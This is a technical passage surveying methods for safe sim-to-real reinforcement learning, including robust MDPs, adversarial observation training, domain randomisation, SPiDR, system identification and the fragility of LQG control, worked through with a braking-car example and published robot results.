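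Singha's main result is a 93.6% fall in visits to trap squares on a 10 × 10 grid. These squares offer a tempting reward but harm the true objective. The test is weak because one simulated annotator is much noisier on trap squares than elsewhere, so disagreement between annotators reveals the traps. A real system would lack that information. The method still helped without the annotators. On a smaller grid, visits fell from about 16 to 4 with only the five value estimates, and to about zero with both the estimates and the annotators.

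The reported scores are also hard to interpret. On the small grid the method's true return was −4.0, better than the −19.8 of ordinary training. But each step deducts 0.1 points and a run lasts at most 40 steps, so a robot that wandered until time ran out would also score −4.0. The method's observed return was 9.1, which suggests that it did reach the goal, worth 10 points. Singha gives the gap between the two returns as 3.2, although they differ by 13.1.

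Two simulated walking tasks add little evidence for the method. In one, the method kept the return near 110, while standard methods reached about 350. Singha regards the higher returns as exploitation of the simulator, but infers this mainly from their size and sudden rise. None of the tests used human judgements or a physical machine.

Even a stronger test would not fully fix the approach, because uncertainty is a poor indicator of errors that all the value estimates share. If the designers set the crash penalty at 100, all five estimates are trained with that number, and with enough training they all converge on a value of 3 points for driving straight on.

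## Second view: train for the worst case

No change to the reward would protect the 19 m controller from a sensor that reads 1 m too long or a road wetter than the simulator's. Robust training prepares a controller for such faults by scoring it on the worst disturbance in a set that the designers choose.

Suppose the set for the braking example covers distance readings that are wrong by up to 1 m, brakes that slow the car by 5 to 6 m/s² and delays of up to 0.1 s. In the worst case, the car needs 22.5 m to stop, travels another 1.5 m before the brakes respond and is 1 m closer to the obstacle than the reading indicates. It therefore has to brake by the time the reading falls to

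22.5 + 1.5 + 1 = 25 m

A controller that follows this rule stops in time under every disturbance in the set, including combinations that nobody tested. The designers don't need to know how often each disturbance occurs, and the controller doesn't need to detect it. The controller also stops in time on its first wet road, before it has any data from one. The drawback is that on a dry road, with accurate readings and no delay, the car stops 6.25 m short of the obstacle instead of 0.25 m.

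### The worst transition rule

An ordinary Markov decision process has one transition rule. A robust Markov decision process has a set of possible rules, called the uncertainty set, and training looks for the controller with the highest value of

min E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where the minimum is over every rule T in the set. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, links this problem to a game for two players. The controller chooses actions to raise the reward, and an opponent chooses the transition rule to lower it.

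A small example from Grand-Clément's notes shows how this can change the best behaviour. A controller repeatedly chooses between two actions. The first leads to a good state, worth 1 point, with probability p, and otherwise to a bad state, worth nothing. The second swaps these probabilities. If p can be anything from 0 to 1, a controller that always takes the same action may never earn a point. A controller that tosses a fair coin reaches the good state half the time whatever p is, and no controller can guarantee more, because p might be exactly one half. In an ordinary Markov decision process, by contrast, at least one of the best controllers never acts at random.

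Finding the best robust controller is intractable in general, so most methods assume that the uncertainty set is rectangular. In the commonest version, the opponent chooses the worst transition for each state and action separately. Training can then work through one step at a time, using a robust form of the rule behind Q-learning:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × min Σ p(s′) × V(s′)

Here V(s′) is the value of the best action in the next state s′, and the minimum is over the next-state probabilities p that the set allows for this state and action. Suppose a fast approach to a bend scores 100 points, or 0 if the car skids, and the chance of a skid in the simulator is 2%. A slow approach scores 97.5 points and can't cause a skid. Without discounting, the fast approach has an expected value of 98 points, so ordinary training selects it. If the set allows a skid probability of up to 3%, the worst-case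 expected value of the fast approach is 97 points, so robust training selects the slow one.

The rectangular assumption can make a controller more cautious than the real system requires. A road has one level of grip, which affects every braking action in the same way. A rectangular set allows the road to have good grip at one speed and poor grip at another, in whatever pattern does the most harm, so the controller trains for roads that can't exist.

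A safety limit makes worst-case training even harder. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) defines the robust constrained problem as maximising the worst-case reward while keeping the worst-case safety result within its limit. The worst transition rule depends on the controller, so it changes during training, and it can differ between the reward and the safety result. For example, weak brakes are the worst case for collisions, while a headwind might be the worst case for journey time.

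### The worst observation

Robust Markov decision processes assume the controller sees the true state. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) developed a counterpart for sensor errors, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. For each state s, it adds a set B(s) of every reading the sensors could give. An opponent picks the most harmful reading from B(s) and the controller acts on it, but the next state depends on that action and the true state. A partially observable Markov decision process, by contrast, gives each reading a probability, so it describes typical errors instead of the worst ones.

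Zhang and colleagues proved a limit on the harm. Let D be the largest change that any permitted error can make to the controller's action probabilities, measured by total variation distance, and let R be the size of the largest single reward. Then the expected total reward falls by at most

2 × (1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) × R × D

If D is zero, the controller acts the same way on every permitted reading and loses no reward. For most controllers, the formula is too loose to be useful. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, it multiplies D by about 19,800, while the total reward can't exceed 100. The limit is therefore informative only if errors shift less than about 0.5% of the action probability.

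But the formula does suggest what to train for, which is a controller whose actions change little when its readings are slightly wrong. Many controllers draw each action from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For these, Zhang and colleagues add a smoothness penalty to training, which for a single action is

max (μ(o) − μ(s))² / 2σ²

where the maximum is over all readings o in B(s). If some permitted error can move the average braking command from 3 to 4 m/s², and σ is 0.5, the penalty is 2. Halving the change cuts the penalty to 0.5. To find the worst reading, the team either ran a randomised search or calculated an upper limit on how far the network's output could move. The upper limit can also certify that no permitted error changes an action by more than a stated amount.

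The penalty worked well in simulated walking tasks. The most damaging of five types of error cut an ordinary humanoid controller's reward from 5,271 to 884. A controller trained with the penalty earned 6,624 with correct readings and 6,074 under the most damaging errors. A simpler remedy, using an existing search method to corrupt the readings during training, did badly. A hopping robot trained with errors on half its steps earned 174 even with correct readings, compared with 3,168 for ordinary training. These scores measure task reward, not how often the robots broke a safety limit.

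Even in theory, robust training against sensor errors can lack a single best answer. Zhang and colleagues proved this with a system of three states, in which the controller can stay or move on at each step. Moving earns 1 point in state 1, and staying earns 1 point in states 2 and 3. The opponent can make any state look like any other. With γ = 0.99, three controllers without memory have these values under the worst errors:

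| Controller | Starting in state 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

No controller is best from every starting state, because none matches the highest value in every column. To score 100 from state 2, a controller must stay at every step whatever the reading, because the opponent could show any reading there. But a controller that always stays scores 0 from state 1, where choosing by coin toss scores 50. The designers therefore have to decide which starting states matter most. The controller that is best with perfect readings scores 100 from every state when there are no reading errors and 0 from every state when there are.

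Memory can help a controller cope with errors in its readings. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* that if the pattern of errors is fixed, the controller faces an ordinary partially observable problem, in which past readings are informative. In a small grid world, errors of one square repeatedly sent a memoryless controller into a trap, while a controller with eight internal memory states reached its goal almost as well as with correct readings.

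For larger tasks, the 2021 paper's method alternates between training two networks, one that produces harmful errors in the sensor readings and one that controls the robot. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the smoothness penalty made the controller much more robust but halved its reward when the readings were correct. Adding memory and training against the error-producing network recovered most of that loss.

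| Training on HalfCheetah | Reward, correct readings | Reward, worst errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7,117 | −660 |
| Memory only | 5,609 | −886 |
| Smoothness penalty | 3,632 | 3,028 |
| Memory and trained opponent | 5,766 | 2,485 |
| Memory, trained opponent and smoothness penalty | 6,157 | 4,806 |

Memory alone gave no protection. A controller presumably has to encounter harmful errors in training before it learns to use its past readings to protect against them.

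### Safety budgets under chosen errors

Liu and colleagues also tried to prevent the violations that chosen errors had caused in their tests. Their robust training repeats three steps:

1. Run the controller on readings that contain the most harmful errors found so far.
2. Update the controller with the Lagrangian method, so that it earns as much reward as it can while keeping violations on those runs within the budget.
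3. Update the search for harmful errors to match the new controller.

The permitted errors start small and grow during training, because large errors at the start can stop the controller from exploring. If the final controller stays within the budget under the errors that raise its safety cost the most, it will stay within the budget under every other permitted error. In practice, the search for those worst errors is approximate, so it is a strong test but does not prove that the controller will always stay within the budget.

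The table shows average violations per run under the most damaging of three search methods. It excludes the search method that produced the higher Drone-Circle figure reported earlier. The worst-case column gives results for training on errors chosen to raise the reward, which push the controller towards breaking its limits. The last column compares that training with ordinary training when the readings are correct.

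| Task | Ordinary training | Training on random noise | Training on worst-case errors | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 184 | 184 | 0.04 | 11% |
| Drone-Run | 79 | 33 | 6.6 | 35% |
| Ant-Run | 121 | 81 | 1.6 | 15% |
| Car-Circle | 89 | 95 | 2.2 | 39% |
| Drone-Circle | 29 | 28 | 6.8 | 49% |
| Ant-Circle | 81 | 55 | 5.7 | 34% |

Training on random noise made no difference in Car-Run, although the controller had no violations when its readings were correct. Worst-case training almost eliminated violations there. Another version, trained on errors that raise the safety cost directly, did equally well but lost 10% of the reward in Car-Run and 40% in Car-Circle. In three of the six tasks, however, the controllers in the table still exceeded their budget of five violations.

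Since the best controller within a budget sits at the safety limit, moving it away from the limit must reduce its reward. The reduction is probably larger in the Circle tasks, because the robot's target circle extends beyond the safe area, whereas in the Run tasks a robot can gain a margin by going a little slower.

Liu and colleagues also tested the smoothness penalty, and it protected safety much less well than it protected reward. It cut violations in Car-Run from 184 to about 14, but left them at 123 in Ant-Run and raised them to 126 in Car-Circle. Smoothness limits the effect of an error, but a controller that drives right along a boundary can still cross it after a small change in its actions, so it also needs to keep enough distance from the boundary.

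Liu and colleagues warn that the method could be expensive outside a simulator, because the controller must collect data while errors are misleading it, and that training may be unstable in complex problems. How well the method works also depends on the kind of error in the set. *TCRL* (2026) extends worst-case training for constrained controllers to errors that are linked over time, which is closer to how a glucose sensor behaves.

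### Why an average over simulators can hide danger

Robot engineers more often use domain randomisation, which is easier. Before each training run, the program draws physical parameters such as mass, friction and motor strength from ranges the engineers choose. The learning algorithm then maximises the average reward over all these simulators, and any safety budget applies to the average cost. Existing training software needs hardly any changes, and thousands of simulators can run in parallel.

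The average is the weakness. Suppose training uses ten roads, nine dry and one wet, and the designers allow a crash rate of 0.1 per stop. The 19 m controller never crashes on the dry roads and always crashes on the wet one, so its average crash rate is

(9 × 0 + 1 × 1) / 10 = 0.1

The controller meets the budget exactly, yet it fails every stop on the wet road. If the car is then sold in a town where it rains all winter, its crash rate for those months is 1. The calculation assumes that the car will drive on the same mix of roads as in training.

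Scoring the controller on its worst few roads would expose the problem. The crash rate over the worst two roads is 0.5, five times the budget. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) describes such methods as a compromise for people who find full worst-case analysis too pessimistic. *On Surprising Effects of Risk-Aware Domain Randomization for Contact-Rich Sampling-based Predictive Control* (2026) studies a related change in robots that plan their movements by simulating many options. The rule for combining results across simulators alters which plans look good.

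But no way of combining the simulators helps if they all share the same error. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which every simulator is close to reality but the trained controller is still unsafe. Two actions can lead to a rewarding but unsafe state, and the safety limit allows a 51% probability of reaching it. In every simulator, the probability is 51% for the first action and 50% for the second. In reality, the probabilities are 52% and 51%. Training picks the first action because it earns more reward and meets the limit in every simulator, but in reality it exceeds the limit. Using the worst simulator instead of the average leads to the same choice, because all the simulators give the same probabilities.

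Wider ranges don't necessarily help either. As and colleagues trained a simulated race car with a simple model of its motion and tested it with a better one that included tyre forces. They widened the range of the throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but the car still broke its safety limit in the test, probably because no throttle setting can reproduce the effect of a sliding tyre. According to *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026), very broad randomisation can also include situations that no controller could solve, which makes training noisier and the controller worse.

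### SPiDR: a penalty for disagreement

As and colleagues designed SPiDR to keep the convenience of domain randomisation and add a safety guarantee. Their starting point is a limit on the real safety cost, similar to the simulation lemma but based on the Wasserstein distance:

1. Take one step from the same state, with the same action, in a simulator and in reality, and let D be the distance between the two results.
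2. Suppose that shifting the state by one unit changes the expected future cost by at most L. The mismatch in this step then adds at most L × D to the future cost.
3. Adding up the discounted effect of every step, and averaging over the simulators, gives

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γ/(1 − γ) × L × average D

The last average is over the states the controller reaches and the actions it takes in the simulators. With γ = 0.99, L = 0.5 per metre and an average mismatch of 1 cm, the extra term is 99 × 0.5 × 0.01, or about 0.5. A controller that must keep its real cost below 5 should therefore keep its simulated cost below 4.5. A controller can also lower the extra term by avoiding states where the simulator is inaccurate.

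Nobody can calculate D without data from the real system. SPiDR replaces it with the disagreement between simulators, on the reasoning that if small changes to the physical parameters alter the prediction a lot, reality may differ a lot too. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a set of physical parameters and run the controller in a simulator that uses them.
2. At each step, give the current state and action to several other simulators with different parameters, and record the next state that each predicts.
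3. Calculate the variance of these predictions for each part of the state, such as position and speed, and add the variances together.
4. Multiply the total by a weight λ and add it to the safety cost for that step.
5. Train the controller on the increased costs with any method for constrained problems, keeping the original budget.

In the braking example, simulators with different levels of grip predict different results for emergency braking but the same result for braking at 3 m/s², because every road in the set has enough grip for it. The penalty therefore favours braking early and gently, which means starting 37.5 m from the obstacle. A large enough penalty could be harmful, however, if it discouraged hard braking when nothing else would avoid a crash.

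The guarantee is that if the penalty is at least as large as the true mismatch requires, the trained controller's expected cost stays within the budget in reality. As and colleagues prove that disagreement can provide such a penalty, but only under several assumptions:

- The expected future cost changes gradually with the state.
- Reality is close to the average of the randomised simulators in every state and for every action, and so is each simulator.
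- The state can vary only within a bounded region.
- The simulators never agree completely.

A plain count of collisions violates the first assumption for the 19 m controller, because a difference of a millimetre can determine whether the car touches the obstacle. The race car's cost function partly avoids this jump by penalising the car's kinetic energy in a collision, so a light touch gets a much smaller penalty than a crash. For the braking car, the square of the impact speed, and therefore the energy, rises steadily from zero as the shortfall in braking distance grows.

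The second assumption limits the error that all the simulators share. It is harder to check because comparing the simulators can't reveal a shared error, so the designers have to judge from experience whether the assumption holds. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) makes the related objection that the guarantee applies to the training procedure, not to the particular controller in its real setting. The guarantee also covers only the average cost, so rare accidents remain possible.

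### SPiDR in simulation and on two robots

As and colleagues compared SPiDR with ordinary domain randomisation on six simulated tasks. In five of them, the test changed physical parameters that had stayed fixed in training, such as the length of a walking robot's torso. The sixth was the race car with the better tyre model. SPiDR met the safety budget in all six tasks, while ordinary randomisation met it in none. Another robust method, RAMU, did about as well as SPiDR on four of the tasks but did not meet the budget with the race car.

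SPiDR needs only modest extra computation. In three tasks, eight simulators per prediction were enough to satisfy the safety constraint, and using up to 32 added little to the training time. Training a controller to balance a pole from camera images took about 33 minutes with SPiDR and 30 minutes without it.

The team tested controllers on real hardware without further training. A remote-controlled car had to reach a target without hitting obstacles or leaving its area, in five trials per controller. A four-legged Unitree Go1 had to follow speed commands, in ten trials per controller, and incurred a cost of 1 at every step when any joint exceeded 75% of its limit. On both robots, controllers trained with ordinary randomisation stayed within the budget in simulation but far exceeded it in reality, while those trained with SPiDR stayed within it.

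Caution did not reduce performance much in these tests. The race car earned more reward with SPiDR, because the faster controllers from ordinary randomisation often overshot the target. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward between simulation and reality. With RAMU, the robot followed the commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while with SPiDR it never fell. That comparison is uneven because RAMU had trained in a single simulator and might have done better with randomisation, which As and colleagues acknowledge.

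A simpler remedy is to keep ordinary randomisation and tighten the budget. When As and colleagues tried this on the real car, with simulated budgets as low as zero, violations fell but the car still exceeded its real budget, partly because training didn't produce a controller with no violations. A tighter budget also imposes the same caution everywhere, including in states where the simulator is accurate.

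The main practical weakness is the choice of λ. As and colleagues recommend starting with a penalty about as large as the safety cost, testing on the real robot, and reducing λ until the real cost is close to the budget. If the starting value is large enough, even the first test is safe, but choosing such a value requires some prior knowledge of how good the simulator is. Only the first deployment is made without data from the real robot.

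*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) builds on SPiDR, using it to train cautious controllers from which a robot continues to learn in its new conditions. In simulated tests, these robots reached nearly the best possible performance without breaking the constraint while they learned. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) notes that SPiDR's training used very limited randomisation in one of the six tasks, steering round obstacles. There, SPiDR varied only the motor settings, by small amounts. This paper trains on much wider ranges and tests at several distances outside them, which better shows where a controller starts to fail.

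### Choosing the set and paying for caution

Every guarantee from robust training stops at the edge of the set. The controller that brakes at 25 m is safe with brakes as weak as 5 m/s². If the real brakes manage only 4 m/s², then even with accurate readings and no delay, it hits the obstacle at

√(15² − 2 × 4 × 25) = √25 = 5 m/s

A larger set would have prevented this crash but would make the car brake even earlier on ordinary days. *Pessimism Principle Can Be Effective* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives a limit on the performance lost to this caution. Suppose training uses an estimate of each controller's real performance that is never too high and never more than 8 points too low. The controller with the highest estimate then performs within 8 points of the best possible one. For example, if the best possible controller scores 100 points, its estimate is at least 92. The chosen controller's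 estimate is at least as high, and its real performance can't be lower than its estimate. The set should therefore be as small as possible while still including the real conditions.

The set's size has to come from expert knowledge or a little data from the real system. If neither is available, the same paper suggests a set that includes every possible transition rule, which it describes as too conservative but still a protection against severe harm. That protection looks doubtful, because if any action can lead to any state, the worst future outcome is the same whatever the controller does. Only the immediate reward then separates one action from another, so a controller rewarded for speed would have no reason to brake. A set that is too large can therefore cause reckless as well as timid behaviour.

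Recent methods are designed to avoid fixing one size at the start. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the size as a robustness budget and adjusts it as the controller learns. *Fuz-RL* (2026) divides the set into levels of increasing uncertainty instead of treating all disturbances alike. They can make training easier, but the designers still choose the largest disturbance.

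That choice can make the task impossible. If the set includes ice that allows a deceleration of only 1 m/s², a car at 15 m/s needs 112.5 m to stop. A controller trained for the worst case has to leave that distance in front of every obstacle, even on a dry road. If the car might have to stop at junctions 100 m apart, it could never reach 15 m/s.

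## Third view: estimate what has changed and correct for it

A car that could measure the road's grip would not have to allow for ice when the road is dry. With accurate readings and no delay, it needs 18.75 m to stop on the dry road, 22.5 m on the wet road and 28.1 m if its brakes can slow it at only 4 m/s². If it knew which distance applied, it could add 25 cm and start braking at that distance. The robust controller always brakes at 25 m, which is earlier than necessary on the dry road and too late with the weakest brakes.

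Researchers who use estimation try to avoid the drawbacks of robust training by finding out which conditions hold. *ASAP* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for teaching humanoid robots athletic movements and argues that domain randomisation can make controllers too conservative for agile skills.

### Predict and correct

The Kalman filter is the standard way to estimate a state from noisy readings. It stores an estimate and its uncertainty, and updates both at every reading. Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s takes a reading every 0.1 s, and its latest distance estimate is 20.5 m, with a standard deviation of 0.4 m.

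1. Predict. The car moves 1.5 m in 0.1 s, so the predicted distance is 19.0 m. If its movement is uncertain by 0.3 m, the uncertainty grows to √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5 m.
2. Correct. The sensor reads 19.6 m, with a random error of 1 m. The filter moves the prediction part of the way towards the reading. The fraction, called the Kalman gain, is 0.5²/(0.5² + 1²) = 0.2, so the new estimate is 19.0 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 19.12 m. The uncertainty falls to 0.45 m.

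Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, write both steps as one equation:

next estimate = Ax̂ + Bu + L(y − Cx̂)

Here x̂ is the current estimate and u is the action. A describes how the system moves by itself, and B describes how it responds to the action. y is the reading, Cx̂ is the reading the estimate implies, and L sets the size of the correction. If the system is linear, the noise is Gaussian and the model is exact, no other estimate has a smaller average squared error.

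A moving car needs the prediction step. Its last ten readings are 0.45 s old on average, so simply averaging them would put the obstacle 6.75 m too far away. The filter moves each old reading forward in time before combining it with the new one.

### What filtering cannot remove

If ten readings each have an independent random error of 1 m, their average has an error of 1/√10 m, or about 0.32 m. If every reading is also 1 m too long, the average is still 1 m too long. A Kalman filter has the same limitation. With the figures above, its estimate settles about 1 m from the truth, while the uncertainty it computes levels off at about 0.5 m, exactly as it would without the bias.

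A better filter cannot remove a constant bias, because an obstacle at 20 m with an accurate sensor produces exactly the same readings throughout the approach as an obstacle at 19 m with a sensor that reads 1 m too long. An error in scale is easier to find, because a sensor that reads 5% too long shows the car closing by 1.575 m per step when its wheels show 1.5 m. Detecting a constant bias requires a second sensor. Da and colleagues include this approach, called sensor fusion, among the main remedies for faulty observations, but it doesn't help if both sensors have the same bias.

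Noise that persists from one reading to the next is also hard to filter. Averaging two Dexcom G6 glucose readings taken five minutes apart, for example, reduces the random error by only 2%, compared with 29% if their noise were independent.

Cameras and depth sensors have errors too complicated for a simple noise model, so engineers train neural networks to remove them. A simulator provides clean images, so engineers can add realistic noise to them and train a network to recover the originals. Da and colleagues describe a system that adds such noise to simulated depth images and uses the colour image to repair real ones. Such a network learns to remove the faults in its training data, so it can't be expected to remove a steady 1 m offset if those data contain none.

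### Fitting the simulator to the real system

System identification, which means estimating how a system responds to actions, usually starts with the simulator's parameters. Engineers record the real system, replay the same actions in simulation and adjust the parameters until the results match. For example, if a real car takes 22.5 m to stop from 15 m/s, setting the simulator's braking deceleration to 5 m/s² reproduces that distance.

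If a vehicle takes 22.5 m to stop from 15 m/s, it could have weak brakes that decelerate it at 5 m/s² with no delay, or delayed brakes that decelerate it at 6 m/s² after 0.25 s. Repeating the test at the same speed would not separate the two explanations. A test at 10 m/s would, because weak brakes give a stopping distance of 10 m and delayed brakes give 10.8 m.

Parameter fitting also cannot add physics that the simulator lacks. Gao and colleagues used one simulator for training and another as a stand-in for reality. When they replayed one second of movement, the simulated body ended up an average of 80.8 mm from where it should have been. Fitting the robot's mass, centre of mass and motor settings reduced this error only to 77.6 mm, while a learned correction to the actions reduced it to 37.9 mm.

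This kind of correction goes back to grounded action transformation, a method by Hanna and Stone, which works as follows:

1. Run the controller on the real system and record what happens.
2. Train one model to predict the real next state from the current state and action.
3. Train a second model to find the action that would produce a given next state in the simulator.
4. During simulation, use the two models together to replace each requested action with one that gives the real result.
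5. Retrain the controller in this corrected simulator, and repeat if necessary.

On the wet road, a request for 6 m/s² slows the real car by 0.5 m/s in 0.1 s. The second model calculates that braking at 5 m/s² does the same in the simulator, so the simulator receives 5 whenever the controller requests 6. The controller then learns to brake earlier. The method fails when no simulated action reproduces the real result, as when the real car slides sideways. *Stochastic Grounded Action Transformation for Robot Learning in Simulation* (2020) extends the method to systems where the same action can have different results. Researchers have since tried grounding for traffic signal control.

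Gao and colleagues replace the two models with a single network, which learns by trial and error what to add to each recorded action so that the simulated robot follows the real one. *TAM* (2026) objects that such corrections usually depend on a particular task, set of actions or round of data collection, so a new controller may need new real-world data.

Dao and Fern compare an action correction with a correction to the motor torque. The torque correction can represent faster effects because it acts at every simulation time step, while the action correction acts only once per decision.

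### Adapting while the controller runs

A simulator fitted before installation does not reflect later changes, such as a heavier load. *RMA* (2021) introduced rapid motor adaptation for legged robots. This method estimates such changes from the robot's recent movements. Training has two phases, both in simulation.

In the first, the controller receives the true physical conditions along with the state. An encoder network compresses these conditions into a shorter list, z, which describes how the robot's behaviour should change. According to *Reinforcement Learning For Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2024), the original system compressed 17 values into eight. The 17 included motor strength, friction and terrain height.

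A real robot cannot measure most of those values, so the second phase trains another network to estimate z from recent states and actions. *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) applies this method to a two-legged robot, using the last 70 time steps, or about two seconds. During this phase the robot acts on the network's imperfect estimates while the simulator supplies the correct z for comparison, so the network learns from the unusual states that its mistakes cause.

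Estimating z is easier than estimating every physical value. For example, a heavy load and worn brakes can both mean that a car has to brake earlier, and the controller does not have to distinguish between them. The method also needs no real-world data for training.

The estimate depends on recent evidence, so this approach suits a walking robot better than the 19 m controller. A walking robot gets information about the ground at every step. A car cruising at a steady 15 m/s has not used its brakes, so its data from the last two seconds are almost the same on a wet road as on a dry one. The difference appears when the car brakes, 19 m from the obstacle. Testing the brakes gently beforehand would not help, because the car can brake gently on either road.

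When a delay is known, the controller should act on a prediction of the state in which its action will take effect. Suppose the brakes respond 0.3 s late and no earlier braking command is pending. A car at 15 m/s will move 4.5 m in that time, so when the distance reading is 23.5 m, the predictor gives the controller 19 m. The controller brakes, and the car starts to slow at 19 m, as it should. If earlier commands are pending, the predictor applies them in order.

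The trained controller stays the same, and its input does not need the queue of pending actions, which would enlarge the state space. But if the true delay is 0.4 s, the car starts to slow at 17.5 m and hits the obstacle at 3.9 m/s. A single prediction also omits information when the results of the pending actions are uncertain.

### Six and a half minutes of walking

Fey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Contact-UAN*, tested a learned correction on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. They wanted the simulator to predict the forces at the joints, which matter for running and landing but are hard to measure, since many humanoids have no reliable torque sensors. Their method has five steps:

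1. Train a walking controller in the ordinary simulator, with domain randomisation, and run it on the real robot for 6.5 minutes while varying its step rate and foot height. Record the commands and sensor readings.
2. Estimate the starting state for each short piece of the recording. The simulator lets the feet sink slightly into the ground, and the depth determines the force. An error of 2 mm can change that force by about half. Networks trained on noisy simulated readings estimate the depth and tilt of each foot on the ground, and the robot's velocity.
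3. Replay the recorded commands in 0.48 s pieces and train a correction network to make the simulated joints move like the real ones. For each joint, it receives the last three position errors and velocities and adjusts the target position.
4. Freeze the correction network, add it to the simulator and train new controllers for running, pushing and jumping. This stage still varies the ground and adds random pushes, but does not randomise the robot's own physical parameters.
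5. Install only the new controller. The correction network stays in the simulator.

The comparison controllers trained without the correction but with extra randomisation of the robot, so the experiment came close to comparing estimation directly with domain randomisation. Each running controller completed five trials at each of three commanded speeds between 1 and 2.5 m/s. The controller trained in the corrected simulator ran about as fast as the comparison controller and used about 20% less torque. At a commanded 3 m/s, the corrected-simulator controller ran at 3.13 m/s, while the comparison controller overheated the motors within seconds and triggered a protective shutdown.

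When the robot had to pull on an exercise band with a set force, the correction reduced the average error by 43%. Both jumping controllers worked when copying a recorded human jump. After further training to jump higher, the comparison controller failed on landing, but the one trained in the corrected simulator landed stably even when people pushed the robot.

Contrary to the concern in *TAM*, this correction carried over to new tasks even though all the real data came from walking. This is probably because it describes individual motors, which follow the same rules whether the robot walks or runs. In a separate simulated test, adding five minutes of running data brought little further benefit.

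Keeping the simulator's physics also reduced the amount of data needed. In another simulated test, controllers trained with a correction based on five minutes of data stayed up for the full length of every run. Fey and colleagues also trained a neural network to replace the whole simulator, using about 33 hours of data, and the best controller trained in it stayed up for an average of 38% of the full length. They describe this as their best effort at adapting somebody else's method, so the comparison may understate what a learned simulator can do.

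The correction has no input for motor temperature and treats each joint separately, so it misses effects that build up with heat or involve several joints. It also stays fixed after training, so it cannot adjust for later wear.

### Data can be dangerous to collect

Real data have to come from a controller that does not yet work properly. Gao and colleagues wanted to correct all 23 joints that their controller used, which would have taken more than 400 recorded movements. The movements overheated the motors, and two robots broke during data collection. The team settled for 100 recordings and a correction for four ankle joints. This smaller correction still reduced the average position error from 61 to 50 mm in a kick and from 159 to 112 mm in a balancing movement that was not in the data.

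Fey and colleagues collect data from gentle movements and rely on the correction to carry over to more dangerous ones. This worked for motors, but it would not work for a fault that appears only in the dangerous manoeuvre, such as a tyre that slides only under hard braking. Their first walking controller also needed domain randomisation before it could collect any data, so estimation partly depended on the approach it was meant to replace.

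Safe data may also contain too little information. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical example in which a nearly optimal controller produces data that contain no information about a parameter the best controller depends on, so collecting more of the same data does not help. The remedy is to deliberately vary the actions, which can itself be risky on a real machine.

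### A confident wrong estimate

Suppose the car's real fault is the 0.25 s delay, but the engineers fit only the strength of the brakes. Every test from 15 m/s gives a stopping distance of 22.5 m, so they conclude that the brakes slow the car at 5 m/s². A thousand more tests would make this figure more precise but not correct. At 10 m/s, the car's calculated stopping distance is therefore 10 m, and it starts braking 10.25 m from the obstacle. It travels 2.5 m before the brakes respond and hits the obstacle at 2.6 m/s.

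Lee and colleagues explain why this happens in general. If none of the candidate models matches the true system, the estimate converges to the one that fits the data best. The remaining error may lie in the direction that matters most for control, and the statistics of the fit are calculated as if it were zero.

Fey and colleagues found a similar problem in simulation. When a cruder estimator supplied the starting states, the network partly learned to correct for errors in those states rather than motor errors. Controllers trained using the cruder estimator survived for 20 s in 49.8% of runs, compared with 96.7% with the better one. After retraining on data with a constant tilt error of up to 2°, however, survival stayed above 97%.

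Designers can also allow for errors in the estimate. *Safe Output-Feedback Adaptive Optimal Control of Affine Nonlinear Systems* (Ogri, Qureshi and colleagues, 2025) uses a safety filter that permits an action only if it is safe for every state within a fixed distance of the estimate. The filter needs a reliable limit on the estimation error, and an unmodelled fault could push the error past that limit.

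### Doyle's proof

Even a correct estimator can be fragile when it is part of a control loop. The linear quadratic regulator is the best controller for a linear system when the state is known exactly and the cost grows with the square of the error and of the control effort. It tolerates large modelling errors. According to *Control System Design* by Bernhardsson and Åström, its gain margin runs from one half to infinity, which means it stays stable if the real actuator has at least half the modelled effect, with no upper limit.

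When readings are noisy, the optimal solution is to give the regulator a Kalman filter's estimate in place of the true state. Engineers call this combination LQG, for linear quadratic Gaussian. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that it has no guaranteed stability margin.

The reason lies in the filter's prediction step, which includes the controller's own actions. Suppose the real actuator has m times its modelled effect. The error in the estimate then follows

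next error = (A − LC) × error + (m − 1)Bu

with the noise left out. If m is exactly 1, the last term vanishes and the controller's actions do not affect the error. Otherwise each action adds to the error, the error changes the next action, and that action adds to the error again. If the filter and the regulator both react strongly, a tiny mismatch can make this cycle grow without limit.

Doyle proved that this can happen with an unstable system of two states. Let q be the penalty on errors relative to control effort, and s the strength of disturbances relative to sensor noise. With f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + s), the loop can be stable only if

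1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df) < m < 1 + 1/(df)

As q and s approach zero, the range widens to at most 0.875 to 1.0625. A wet road that cuts braking from 6 to 5 m/s² corresponds to m = 0.83, which a regulator with perfect state information would tolerate but this loop would not. With q and s both at 1,000, an actuator only 0.1% stronger than modelled makes the system unstable. Therefore, no positive margin holds for every LQG design.

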